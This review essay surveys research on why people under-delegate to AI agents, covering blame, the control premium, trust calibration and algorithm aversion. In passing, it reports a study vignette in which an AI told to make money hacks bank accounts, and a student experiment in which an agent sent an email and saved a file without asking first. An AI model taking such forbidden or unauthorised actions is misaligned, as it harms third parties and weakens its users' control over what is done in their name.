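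An AI system cannot be legally at fault, which can leave more blame for the people involved. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases where generative AI had contributed to unintended harm, such as a loss of data. When the jurors could divide the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself, 36% gave the AI a share. After the researchers told them that an AI cannot bear legal fault, some of its share moved to the user or the victim in 27% to 73% of these cases, depending on the method of calculation.

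Using an algorithm doesn't seem to protect people from being judged by results either. Ismagilova and Ploner (2025), in *Ain’t blaming you*, had one participant handle a risky investment for another, either personally or with an algorithm. In both cases, the investors' rewards and penalties depended heavily on how the investment turned out. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior* (2025), participants shifted responsibility to a human adviser only about two points more than to an AI adviser, and did not punish a decision maker less for following the human.

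The evidence on blame is mixed. In some laboratory work, people escaped punishment more easily after delegating a harmful choice to a machine than to a person. Blame may also depend on how much discretion each party has. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) includes cases where one party tells another simply to make money, and the other decides to hack bank accounts. Participants blamed the hacker more than the one who gave the instruction, whether the hacker was a human or an AI. If that holds more widely, a supervisor who approves every step might take on blame that she would otherwise have shared with the agent's developer, so close control would protect her poorly from blame, in addition to its other drawbacks.

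Telling supervisors to worry less won't help much if they are blamed for bad outcomes. Rabin and Bazerman recommend that organisations judge decisions by what people knew when they made them. A $100,000 investment with a 20% chance of returning $1 million is an excellent bet, but it fails four times in five, and if a firm punishes those failures, its employees will soon stop proposing such investments. Similarly, managers will soon stop letting agents work unchecked on low-stakes, reversible tasks if they are punished for one unlucky result.

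### A student experiment with a general-purpose agent

Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor*, observed 20 computer science students using OpenClaw, an agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. Each student gave it the same five tasks in the same order, with invented documents and a test email account. After each task, the students answered several questions on a scale from 1 to 5, including how well the agent had done, how much they trusted it and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

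| Task | Success | Trust | Wish to be asked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students mentioned that the agent had sent the email without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret". In their view, the students regretted that the agent had done more than they would have authorised, though most thought the email itself was adequate or good.

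Errors may still have contributed, since the email also received the lowest rating for success. The fixed order and a question that asked for the riskiest or most confusing aspect could also have affected the answers. The agent hadn't clearly exceeded its authority, since the task was to send an email. One student admitted telling the agent to send it but still thought it should have stopped for a review. The schedule is a better example of unexpected action. Eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a file without telling them, although they generally found the schedule useful.

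The students' wishes look fairly close to what the cost test implies. They wanted to approve emails, which can't be unsent and take less than a minute to read. They were much less interested in approving the assignment check, even though it had the highest stakes of the five, because the agent only gave an opinion and they could verify it before submitting anything.

### A survey of 45 everyday uses

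In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. Each person rated nine of 45 uses of AI, one chosen at random from each of nine areas of life. The main question was how much of the task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it. People wanted the AI to do none of the task in 16% of answers, all of it in 15%, and part of it in the rest. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average was highest for travel (2.40) and communication (2.37) and lowest for mental health and emotional support (1.51).

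People who trusted the AI more wanted to delegate more to it. After adjustment for other factors, each extra point of trust on a five-point scale was associated with about 0.47 points more delegation. People who had used AI for the same task before, or who expected savings from it, also wanted to delegate more. People who worried that automation would make life less fulfilling wanted to delegate less, which suggests that some people want to do certain tasks for their own sake. Concern about privacy made no measurable difference after the same adjustment.

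Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people want "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and a person keeps the final say. Some written answers fit this description well, such as one from a respondent who wanted the AI to find appointment times but ask before confirming any. But only 8.8% of the written answers explicitly asked for review, approval or a final decision, while 48% asked the AI to carry out the task or produce the finished result. Other respondents may have taken approval for granted, but the answers don't show that most people want to approve each step.

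Surveys like this can show which tasks people feel most protective about and help decide where an agent should stop and ask by default. But they are weak evidence of what people would do with a working agent. Wheeler and colleagues note that preferences may change once people experience real errors and benefits. Hypothetical questions about money can also produce careless answers. The median respondent said they would pay $10 for a one-time service, while the highest answer was $200,000.

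Stated preferences alone also can't show over-control, because they don't supply the numbers the cost test needs. A person who wants no AI help with emotional support may be misjudging the AI's reliability, or may value human company. Neither the students nor the survey respondents had to give up time or money for approval, so their answers don't show how much of either they would give up for it.

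## Paying to decide for oneself: the control premium

A supervisor may keep a task that an agent would do better because they like making the decision. The control premium is the expected gain a person gives up to decide personally. Economists measure it in experiments where keeping control costs money.

People keep decisions for other reasons too. An overconfident person keeps a task because she expects to do it better than anyone else, and a risk-averse person may keep it because the delegate seems less predictable. To isolate the control premium, an experimenter must know what each participant believes about her own chances of success, and remove or measure the effect of risk.

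### Betting on oneself or on a partner

In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) let participants choose between a bet that paid if they answered a quiz question correctly and one that paid if a partner answered a different question correctly. Given participants' separately stated beliefs, people who cared only about money would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time. Participants did so 64.9% of the time, and on average were willing to give up 8 to 15% of their expected earnings to keep control.

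Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012) describe the design at length in an earlier version of the paper. The participants, mostly students at the University of Delaware, saw each question for 15 seconds and estimated the chance that they or their partner would get it right. They learned about the bets only after making these estimates. Both bets paid either $20 or nothing, so they differed only in the probability of winning, and risk aversion gave participants no reason to prefer the bet on themselves.

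Participants also had a reason to state their beliefs honestly. Suppose someone put her chance of answering a question correctly at 60%. The computer then drew a random percentage. If it was below 60%, her pay depended on her answer, and if it was higher, she got a lottery with that chance of winning. A false estimate could not help her and might leave her with the worse of the two options.

If their beliefs had been accurate, participants would have bet on themselves half the time. In the 2012 version, overconfidence explained about two-thirds of the excess over half, and the control premium explained the rest. The premium mattered mostly in close calls. When the two chances were within ten percentage points of each other, participants bet on themselves 65.8% of the time, compared with a predicted 53.8%. When the chances differed by more than 20 points, participants almost always took the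 better bet. On a strict reading, 45 of the 69 participants whose choices followed a consistent rule showed no premium, 18 paid for control, and six paid to avoid it.

The premium may also depend on how visible its cost is. In the three main groups of the 2012 version, participants had their own estimates on the screen when they chose, and they bet on themselves 59.9% of the time. The 64.9% rate came from a fourth group of 22 people, who saw the questions but never estimated probabilities. The difference could be chance (p = 0.07), but Owens and colleagues suspect that people bet on themselves less often when they can see from their estimates what control will cost.

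People know more about their own abilities than a stranger's, so a dislike of unknown odds could also have looked like a wish for control. To check this, the researchers told some participants their partner's score on an earlier quiz, how confident the partner was, and how often other people had answered the question correctly. This information did not reduce individual premiums.

Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz used a different method in 2014. One participant, the principal, could choose a project and how much effort to put into it, or leave both choices to an agent. More effort cost more money but made success more likely. The principal named the lowest effort from the agent at which she would delegate. At that level, delegating and keeping control should have been equally attractive to her. Each option was a lottery with known chances and payoffs, and participants later priced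 the same lotteries without any right to decide attached. If a principal valued the delegation lottery at $12 and the control lottery at $10, the right to decide must have been worth $2 to her. Her attitude to risk affects both prices, so the comparison allows for it. Most principals placed a positive value on the right. But their decisions also affected the agent's earnings, so some principals may have valued power over another person.

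### Algorithms as advisers

Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017), in *The intrinsic value of choice*, used algorithms as the delegates, so their experiment is the closest of these to supervising an AI agent. They analysed the choices of 50 people recruited through University College London. On each trial, a participant saw two new shapes and tried to pick the better one. In the gain block, the right shape earned £10 and the wrong one earned nothing. In the loss block, the right shape cost nothing and the wrong one cost £10.

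Participants first did 120 trials alone, looking for a rule for picking the better shapes. The outcomes were actually random, and everyone was right half the time, so deciding alone was worth £5 on average in the gain block and −£5 in the loss block.

They could then delegate. Each trial had a different algorithm, with its success rate and fee shown on the screen. Participants either picked a shape or let the algorithm pick, and they did not see the outcome. Delegating was the better choice on half the trials.

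Take a gain trial on which the algorithm is right 90% of the time and charges £1. By the researchers' formula, delegating is worth

0.90 × £10 − £1 = £8

which is £3 more than deciding alone. If the same algorithm charges £5, delegating is worth £4, and the participant should keep the choice. The formula deducts the full fee, although participants owed it only when the algorithm was right. Correcting for that raises the two values to £8.10 and £4.50, which changes neither decision.

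Participants delegated on only about 29% of trials in each block. When delegating was better, they kept the choice 47% of the time in the gain block and 48% in the loss block. When keeping the choice was better, they delegated about 5% of the time. Careless clicking would have produced the two errors about equally often. Participants did £0.71 worse per trial in the gain block, and £0.68 worse in the loss block, than they would have with the best possible decisions. They were paid £7 plus the average result of ten random trials, so their reluctance to delegate cost them roughly 70p each.

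In the gain block, the average participant was as likely to delegate as not when the algorithm's expected value was £8.15. That is £3.15 more than the £5 she could expect from deciding alone, and this difference is the control premium. The algorithm in the example, which would have gained her £3, therefore had about an even chance of being chosen. In the loss block the premium was £4.18, though it varied a lot between people, and the researchers found no reliable difference between the two blocks. So there was no clear sign that people were more willing to delegate decisions that could only hurt them, as they might have been in order to avoid regret.

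Overconfidence explains only a little of this. On average, participants thought they picked the right shape 57% of the time. When Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues used each person's own estimate instead of the true 50%, the premiums fell to £2.50 and £3.53. Participants still chose for themselves on more than 40% of the trials where, by their own estimates, delegating was better.

In a separate task, participants chose between sure amounts and 50–50 gambles. The researchers used these choices to estimate each person's risk aversion and loss aversion, and included both in the analysis. Neither predicted who delegated. Risk aversion should in any case have favoured delegating to the good algorithms, because deciding alone gave a 50% chance of winning £10, while the 90% algorithm offered an almost certain gain.

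Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues conclude that participants knew they were paying for control. When participants were asked afterwards how often they had decided correctly whether to delegate, their average answer was very close to the true figure of about 74%. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because someone can know that she got a quarter of her decisions wrong without knowing that she delegated too little, and individuals' answers correlated only weakly with their performance. Some participants may also have doubted that an algorithm could be right 90% of the time about shapes in which they had found no pattern. Anyone who assumed a lower success rate would appear to be paying for control.

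### Human and AI delegates

Every adviser in that experiment was an algorithm, so we can't tell whether participants wanted to decide for themselves or just didn't want a machine to decide. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025), in *Delegating in the Age of AI*, separated these two motives by asking each participant about both an AI agent and a human agent. They ran two laboratory experiments with real incentives, one on hiring and one on forecasting. Participants delegated too little to both agents, even when they knew the agents performed better than they did, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the human.

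This complicates the view that people are reluctant to delegate because they distrust machines. Algorithm aversion means choosing a human's judgement over an algorithm's even though the algorithm performs better. Often that human is the person choosing, so a dislike of algorithms and a wish to decide for oneself lead to the same behaviour. Suppose 40% of people would hand a decision to an algorithm that would do better than they would, but only 30% would hand it to an equally good person. Then the reluctance isn't specific to machines, even though the 60% who refused the algorithm might appear to distrust it. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf suggest that algorithm aversion may come less from distrust of AI than from a general preference for autonomy, and that anyone promoting algorithms should address concerns about control as well as trust.

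*Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) found more demand for delegating a moral decision to an AI than to a human, in two experiments with 5,639 participants in total. Bohnet and Zeckhauser's participants similarly wanted better odds when a person decided their payment than when a draw of marbles did. An AI agent may therefore start with an advantage over a human assistant, at least among people who know how good it is.

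Outside the laboratory, people usually don't know how often an agent succeeds. A developer sees no accurate success rate beside each command, and she may keep a task because she doubts the agent. The experiments indicate only that some under-delegation would remain even if she had perfect information. A record of the agent's last 100 tasks should help a supervisor who underestimates the agent, but it would help much less if the supervisor already knows the agent is better and wants to do the work anyway.

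### People who would rather not choose

A sizeable minority would pay to have someone else decide. In *Choosing (not) to choose*, Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026) measured this online in 1,422 people, using decisions in which participants had nothing to gain by choosing well.

Each participant first made ten choices between two lotteries. One lottery always offered a 25% chance of 600 points and a 75% chance of 1,600. The researchers varied the other to estimate which version the participant would like equally. They then offered her this pair and asked, at various prices, whether she wanted to pick one herself or let an anonymous stranger pick for her. Some prices were negative, so she would earn a bonus for picking. Since she liked the lotteries equally, it shouldn't have mattered to her who picked, so overconfidence, risk aversion and doubts about the stranger's judgement can't explain a decision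 to keep the choice.

About 54% of participants were willing to pay to choose for themselves, 27% were willing to pay to have the stranger choose, and 19% would pay nothing either way. Those who wanted to choose would give up 14% of the lottery's expected value on average, and those who wanted the stranger to choose would give up 9%. Across all participants, the average premium was 67 points, or 5% of the expected value. The median was 12 points, less than 1%, so the typical participant hardly cared who chose, and a smaller number with strong preferences pulled the average up.

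Established questionnaires about the desire for control did not predict who would pay, so an employer would probably struggle to identify people who would pay for control by asking them. Participants who described themselves as more willing to take risks tended to pay more. Supervisors who keep tasks because they like deciding may therefore be different people from those who keep them out of caution.

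In a further experiment, 195 participants could leave the choice to a coin toss instead of a stranger. The average premium halved, to 33 points. Among the participants whose choices were most consistent, it was 15 points, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. Much of the original premium seems to reflect a reluctance to let another person decide. This result is consistent with what Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf found, but it doesn't establish how people feel about letting an AI agent decide, because a coin has no judgement or goals. Freundt and colleagues also can't rule out that some participants liked or disliked leaving things to chance.

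Estimates of the premium vary widely, from 5% in Freundt and colleagues' experiment to 8 to 15% in the quiz experiment and about 30% in the shape task, where people gave up £2.50 of what an algorithm would have earned them to avoid using it. This may be partly because Freundt and colleagues showed participants the price of choosing as a plain number, whereas the shape task required them to multiply a success rate by £10 and subtract a fee, 120 times. Someone who kept the choice whenever the answer wasn't obvious would appear to value control highly. This probably inflates the 30% estimate somewhat, so 5% looks like the better guide to how much people value choosing for its own sake.

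### A mistake or a preference?

It isn't irrational to pay for something one enjoys. A person may enjoy baking her own bread even though she knows the bakery's is better and, counting her time, cheaper. According to Owens and colleagues, people who lose money because they overestimate themselves are worse off by their own standards, but that is much less clear if they lose it because they like being in control.

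Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues speculate that the liking for choice works as a rule of thumb, because what people choose for themselves usually suits them better than what others choose for them. Choosing also teaches people which actions lead to good results. Neither benefit was available in the shape task, where there was no taste to satisfy and no pattern to learn. Work with agents includes both kinds of case. Someone booking a holiday knows things about her own preferences that an agent doesn't. A developer correcting a date format on an invoice has no such advantage, so the rule of thumb gives her no good reason to insist on doing it by hand.

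Even a real preference does not prove that people are better off with more choices. Freundt and colleagues point out that they observed the preference only in people who had the option to delegate. A participant might have been happier if someone had picked a lottery for her without offering her the choice. Similarly, a user may want to answer every approval prompt that appears but not mind when the software acts without one, so her wish to answer them is poor evidence that the software should show them.

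Who pays for control also matters. Suppose an agent could fix a bug for $5, while a developer would need two hours, worth $180, and would get $20 worth of satisfaction from fixing it herself. If she ran her own business, she would delegate, because she would otherwise pay an extra $175 for that satisfaction. As an employee she may well keep the task, since her employer bears the cost. Laboratory participants paid for control out of their own earnings, so they had a financial reason to delegate, which many supervisors lack.

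An employer might still accept some of this loss. Freundt and colleagues note that economists have used a taste for autonomy to explain why some people accept lower earnings in science or self-employment, though other explanations are hard to rule out. Letting a programmer keep a few tasks she enjoys could be a cheap way to retain her. This is still under-delegation, but it isn't a mistake if the employer knows what is lost and thinks the trade is worthwhile. The argument fails when the loss falls on people who haven't agreed to it. A doctor who likes making diagnoses personally has no right to do so when a more accurate system would serve patients better.

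### From the laboratory to an agent at work

These experiments involved quick choices and small sums, and nobody's job or reputation depended on the result. In the online lottery experiment, the average premium was worth less than 7p. Freundt and colleagues repeated it with higher stakes among students in Switzerland and found a similar pattern, but even those premiums were mostly below a dollar.

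Several differences suggest that the premium would be smaller at work. Choosing a shape takes a moment, while the invoice developer needs two minutes to read a command properly and rarely enjoys it. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues expect choice to be worth less when it is unpleasant, and think that delegation might then have a value of its own. Most people would also probably pay to stop by the hundredth approval prompt of the day. Freundt and colleagues say that if autonomy is like other goods, each additional choice is worth less to someone who already has many.

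People may want control more when the work is interesting or part of their identity, as software design is for many programmers. They may also want it more when an agent could disregard their wishes. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues describe an experiment by Fehr and others in which people kept authority at their own expense. The experimenters thought this was mainly because people disliked the idea that a delegate could overrule them.

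It is unclear whether the premium will matter less as agents improve. The quiz participants nearly always gave up control once the other bet's chance of winning was more than 20 percentage points higher, which suggests the premium will matter less. But the average participant in the shape task kept control until the algorithm's advantage was worth about £3 on a £10 choice, equivalent to roughly 30 percentage points.

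These experiments also offered only all-or-nothing choices. Participants who delegated had no further say, whereas someone using an AI agent can hand over the work but keep a veto, or approve a plan and leave the rest to the agent. If people mainly value the final say, either arrangement might satisfy them with far less effort than doing the task by hand.

Evidence from real firms is thinner. Innessa Colaiacovo and Rembrand Koning studied 199 startup founders in a Harvard Business School working paper of June 2026. According to the summary in *AI delegation is a management choice not a capability test*, the founders' adoption of AI depended as much on their willingness to delegate as on their beliefs about what the AI could do. One would expect this if a control premium operates outside the laboratory. But founders may be unwilling to delegate for many other reasons, including fear of blame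 and the effort of explaining a task to an agent. The result therefore does not show how much of their reluctance comes from wanting to decide.

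## Trust, self-confidence and reactions to an agent's mistakes

A supervisor who cares only about results should hand over a task when she expects the agent to do it better than she would. To judge this, she has to estimate both the agent's reliability and her own, and she can be wrong about either. Trust here means a belief about how likely an agent is to do a task well. It influences reliance, which is what the person actually leaves to the agent, but other factors affect reliance too. A developer may trust an agent and still check its commands because her employer insists, or distrust it and use it anyway because the work is due tomorrow.

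### Trust compared with self-confidence

In 1994, John Lee and Neville Moray reported an experiment in which people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant, controlling parts of it by hand or leaving them to automatic controllers. The operators rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual control. They generally used automatic control when their trust exceeded their self-confidence, and manual control when their self-confidence was higher. Individual operators also tended to favour manual or automatic control for reasons that the ratings did not capture.

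People who modestly overestimate themselves and underestimate an agent can end up doing work the agent would do better. Suppose a developer fixes 75% of a certain kind of bug at the first attempt and an agent fixes 90%. If she thinks she fixes 85% and the agent 80%, she will do the work by hand. Correcting either belief would lead her to delegate, so a record of her own attempts could be as useful as a record of the agent's.

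In a 2004 review, Lee and Katrina See set out what makes trust appropriate. Calibrated trust matches how reliable the system is on the task. Too much trust leads to misuse and too little to disuse. Trust should also have good resolution, meaning it rises and falls with real differences in capability. Someone who trusts an agent that is 60% reliable about as much as one that is 95% reliable has poor resolution, even if her trust is right on average. Trust can also vary in how specific it is to one function or situation. Specificity is hard to achieve with a general-purpose agent, which may be excellent at correcting date formats and poor at negotiating prices.

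Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, studied these questions with a simulated AI assistant. Their 240 American participants did three kinds of task in varying order: finding grammatical errors, planning one-day trips and answering questions about pictures. The researchers scripted the assistant to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on trips and 90% on pictures. Each task had ten rounds. In every round, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer, and then saw the correct answer. They also rated, from 0 to 100, how likely the AI was to be right next time and how confident they were in themselves.

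Each belief predicted delegation when the other was held constant. Thinking the AI 10 points more likely to be right raised the odds of delegating by about 21%, and 10 more points of self-confidence lowered them by about 14%. The effects are similar in size and opposite in direction, as Lee and Moray's comparison implies, but they are modest. A participant who delegated half the time would delegate about 55% of the time after coming to think the AI 10 points more accurate. Someone who always picked the answer that seemed more likely to be right would often have switched completely, so other things must have affected the choice, perhaps including the wish to decide for oneself.

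Participants carried some of their trust in the AI from one task to the next. If their belief in the AI was 10 points higher at the end of one task, it was about 3 points higher at the start of the next. Biswas and colleagues treat all of this carry-over as irrational, because the AI's accuracy on one task had no bearing on its accuracy on the next. But participants couldn't know that, and a real model that does well at one kind of task often does well at others, so some carry-over is sensible.

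People's starting belief in the agent was also roughly 8 points higher for each extra point of general trust in automation, measured on a five-point scale. Two supervisors can therefore have very different opinions of the same agent before either has seen it do anything.

### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

The best-known evidence that people judge a machine's mistakes harshly comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five studies with nearly 2,400 participants. In the first study, participants acted as admissions officers and used application data to predict the percentile at which real business students had performed among their classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data.

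One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw how accurate they were. Another saw the model's forecasts and the true results, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether to use their own forecasts or the model's for ten rounds that paid $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the true result.

In all four studies that varied what participants saw, Dietvorst and colleagues found that those who had seen a model's forecasts were less likely to choose the model. In two of these studies, participants ranked American states by their number of airline passengers, and in another they chose between the model's forecasts and a different participant's. People made 15–29% more error than the model when predicting students' results, and 90–97% more when ranking states.

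Across the five studies, 741 participants saw both the model's forecasts and a human's, and 83% of them saw the model do better. As a group, these 741 participants were still among the least likely to choose the model. Seeing the model's performance lowered confidence in the model in all four studies, while seeing the human's performance reliably lowered confidence in the human in only one. The evidence is weaker in one of the airline studies, where the difference could be due to chance if the analysis includes only participants who saw the model do better.

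Participants had good reason to think less of the model after seeing its forecasts. In the larger airline study, people who had seen no forecasts expected it to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, and those who had seen some expected 15 or 16. It ranked 6 correctly. On the student task, the model missed by about 22 percentiles on average, and the participants by about 27. Someone who answered "50" every time would have missed by about 25. The model was not very accurate, but participants erred by choosing a forecaster that was even worse.

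Lower trust doesn't explain all of this. Most people who expressed equal confidence in the model and the human chose the human, especially after they had seen the model perform. In the larger airline study, even among participants who believed the model would make perfect predictions more often than they would, only 63% chose the model if they hadn't seen it perform, and 55% if they had.

### How far trust should fall

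How much one error should change a supervisor's mind depends on what she has already seen. For a record that includes errors, Laplace's rule puts the error rate at

(k + 1)/(n + 2)

after k errors in n actions. After 100 actions without an error, the estimate is about 1%. If the next action goes wrong, it nearly doubles, to 1.9%. That is still below the 2.3% at which reading a $200 command becomes worthwhile, so the developer in the invoice example should keep letting such commands run. If the action after that also fails, the estimate rises to 2.9% and she should start reading them. She should stop again after about 28 more actions without an error. A sharp fall in trust can therefore be well calibrated, provided that trust also recovers, which it can't do if she takes the work back.

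Biswas and colleagues measured how far people's beliefs actually move. At the start of each task, participants said how likely the AI was to be right, and what they would think after one right answer and after one wrong one. Suppose someone says 60%, rising to 68% after a right answer and falling to 48% after a wrong one. She is treating her first opinion as if it rested on four earlier answers. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

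change in belief = (outcome − previous estimate)/(4 + t)

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and t is the number of answers seen so far, including the new one. If the first answer is wrong, her belief should change by (0 − 0.6)/5, a fall of 12 points. On average, participants moved in the right direction but only about half as far as the rule required. This person would fall by about 6 points, to 54%.

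The estimate is less precise than it looks. In the strictest analysis, Biswas and colleagues could use only 3,430 updates from 7,200 rounds, partly because some participants' hypothetical answers were inconsistent. Random error in those answers would also make people seem to learn more slowly than they do. More lenient analyses gave nearly the same result, with updates between 47% and 49% of the required size.

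The airline study found both slow learning and algorithm aversion. Its participants cut their estimate of the model by about half when the truth called for a larger cut, but they still became more likely to reject it. People can learn too little from a machine's errors and still abandon it too readily if they judge it by a stricter standard than they apply to themselves. Slow learning also protects unreliable agents, because a supervisor who starts out too trusting may need to see many failures before she changes her mind.

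### Letting people change the result

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested whether people would accept an imperfect algorithm if they could alter its forecasts. Participants predicted students' percentiles on a mathematics test or ranked states by air travel. They knew the model's average error, which was 17.5 percentiles or 4.3 ranks. Before making 20 paid forecasts, most chose between using the model and relying only on themselves. The groups differed in how much they could change the model's forecasts if they chose it.

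| Experiment | Chose the model: no changes allowed | Chose the model: small changes to any forecast | Chose the model: unlimited changes to 10 of 20 forecasts | Accuracy compared with no changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Test scores, 288 people | 32% | 76% (up to 10 percentiles) | 73% | Better with either kind of change |
| 2. Air travel, 1,040 people | 47% | 75% (up to 5 ranks) | 77% | Slightly better with small changes, possibly by chance; no better with 10 unlimited changes |
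| 3. Test scores, 816 people | 47% | 71%, 71% and 68% (up to 10, 5 and 2 percentiles) | Not tested | Better at all three limits |

The size of the permitted change hardly mattered. In the third experiment, the right to move a forecast by up to 2 percentiles attracted almost as many people as the right to move it by up to 10. People also didn't use all the freedom they had. Those who could adjust forecasts by up to 10 percentiles moved them by about 5 on average, and those limited to 2 moved them by 1.3.

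Accuracy improved mainly because more people used the model, and their adjustments contributed little. A fourth experiment, with 818 people, had two rounds of ten forecasts. In the first round, people who had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged made smaller errors than people who could change them freely. In the second round, everyone chose their own method. The average error was 17.9 percentiles for those who adjusted the model's forecasts within a limit of 10, 18.2 for those who used them unchanged, 20.3 for those who changed them freely and 24.5 for those who ignored the model. Some of the difference may reflect the kinds of people who chose each method.

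The fourth experiment also suggests that a little control makes people more tolerant of errors. After learning how far off their first-round forecasts were, only participants who couldn't change the model became significantly less satisfied with their method. Of those who had been able to change it, 30% then chose to use it unchanged, compared with 12% of those who hadn't been able to. This tolerance is useful when the model is better than the person, but if the model were worse, the same control might lead people to keep using it for too long.

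For AI agents, these results favour letting a supervisor edit an agent's plan or draft over making her accept or reject it whole. But a supervisor's edits take time, whereas editing took the participants almost no extra effort, because in the first three experiments they had to enter 20 forecasts whichever method they chose. Suppose the right to edit raises the share of people who use an agent from 47% to 70%, as in the third experiment, and that the edits don't improve the work. Out of 100 people, 23 more benefit from the agent, but all 70 now spend time editing. The right to edit is then worthwhile only if the benefit to each person of using the agent is worth more than about three times the time they spend editing. It is also hard to limit the damage from an edit to an agent's work, because a change to a database command, for example, can't be capped at 2%.

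### When people prefer the algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore point out in *Algorithm appreciation* (2019) that even in the 2015 studies, participants who hadn't seen any forecasts chose the model more often than the human, so people did not start out averse to algorithms. Their own experiments compared advice from an algorithm with identical advice from other people.

In one of them, 202 participants guessed a man's or woman's weight from a photograph, received a piece of advice and guessed again. The advice was always 163 pounds, one pound below the true weight. Some participants read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, since the algorithm simply averaged the earlier participants' guesses. Logg and colleagues measured

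weight on advice = (final guess − first guess)/(advice − first guess)

which is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it. The average was 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for people. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds would therefore move to 152 on an algorithm's advice and to 149 on other people's.

This is a preference for algorithms over other people, and people can have it while relying too little on both. The advice was nearly perfect, so participants would have done best to adopt it completely, but on average they moved less than halfway toward it. The preference also weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made them less accurate. This may be a problem for agents too, because the people who supervise them are often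 experts in the work. An expert may be justified in trusting her own judgment over other people's and still trust it too much over the agent's.

Errors may count so heavily against algorithms partly because people don't expect algorithms to learn from them. In *How to overcome algorithm aversion*, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) asked 200 people how well humans and algorithms could learn and improve at a task. Participants rated humans 5.8 out of 7 and algorithms 4.6 for recommending medical treatment. For judging personality, they rated humans 5.5 and algorithms 4.7.

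They then asked 300 people to choose either a psychologist or an algorithm to evaluate someone's personality, with the chance of a $1 bonus for picking the accurate one. Participants knew nothing about the psychologist's record. When they knew nothing about the algorithm's record either, 26.7% chose the algorithm. That share was 50.5% when they read that the algorithm had been right 80% of the time, and 66.3% when they read that it had been right 60% of the time in its first three months, 70% in its first six months and 80% in its first year.

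Reich and colleagues attribute the last increase to evidence of learning. A simpler explanation also fits the figures. If they are cumulative and the workload was steady, the algorithm must have been right about 90% of the time in the second half of the year. That would make it a better choice than an algorithm with a constant 80% accuracy, whatever people believe about learning.

Changing what an algorithm was called also had a large effect on delegation. Participants could judge the quality of an artwork themselves or leave the judgment to the algorithm. When the researchers called it an "algorithm", 43.6% delegated, compared with 66.7% when they called it a "machine learning algorithm". Participants learned nothing about its accuracy from the new name, so the increase had little to do with calibrated trust.

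People have some reason to doubt that AI agents learn from their mistakes. Correcting a coding agent does not normally change its underlying model, so the same mistake can return in the next session unless someone writes down an instruction to prevent it. A supervisor who expects an agent to learn like a junior colleague may stop checking its work too soon.

### Two meta-analyses

Two meta-analyses from 2025, each combining the results of many studies, compare how people respond to AI and to humans. Both express the difference as Cohen's d, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. A negative d means people favour the human. At d = −0.5, if one person rated a human and another rated an AI, the human would get the higher rating about 64% of the time.

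Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, combined 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They propose that people favour AI only when they see it as more capable than humans and see no need for personalisation (treatment that takes account of the individual). The effect size (d) was 0.27 where both conditions held and −0.50 elsewhere. According to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*, forecasting a product's sales meets both conditions, but diagnosing skin cancer and recommending films do not, because people see a need for personalisation in these tasks however good the AI is.

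People seem to respond as badly to AI when either it is less capable or the task is personal as when both are true. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* reports the effect for each of the four combinations, with eight outliers removed. The effect was positive for capable AI on impersonal tasks (0.27) and negative for the other three: capable AI on personal tasks (−0.43), less capable AI on impersonal tasks (−0.47), and less capable AI on personal tasks (−0.36). A more accurate agent may therefore gain little acceptance for tasks that people regard as personal.

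This explains much of the disagreement between the experiments. Estimating a weight is impersonal and suits a computer, while judging someone's personality is more personal. Watching a model make mistakes makes people think it is less capable, which can turn appreciation into aversion. The explanation doesn't fit every result, because Logg and colleagues also found that people preferred an algorithm's advice when predicting romantic attraction. Even for capable AI on impersonal tasks, Qin and colleagues expect the effect in 80% of comparable settings to fall between −0.14 and 0.67, so some would still show mild aversion. Their ratings of capability and personalisation came from a group of coders, who may have seen a task differently from the people doing it. MIT Sloan gives the example of screening job applications, which a recruiter may find impersonal and an applicant very personal.

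Zehnle and colleagues (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, analysed 440 effect sizes from 76,142 participants over two decades of experiments on consumers. On average, they found a small aversion to AI (d = −0.21). It was stronger for robots than for AI assistants or plain algorithms, and stronger in transport and public safety than in business and management. It also shrank over time and was close to zero in the most recent years, particularly for judgements of competence. More realistic studies found smaller effects. Dislike of AI itself is therefore a weak explanation for over-control at the end of 2026, at least in ordinary office work.

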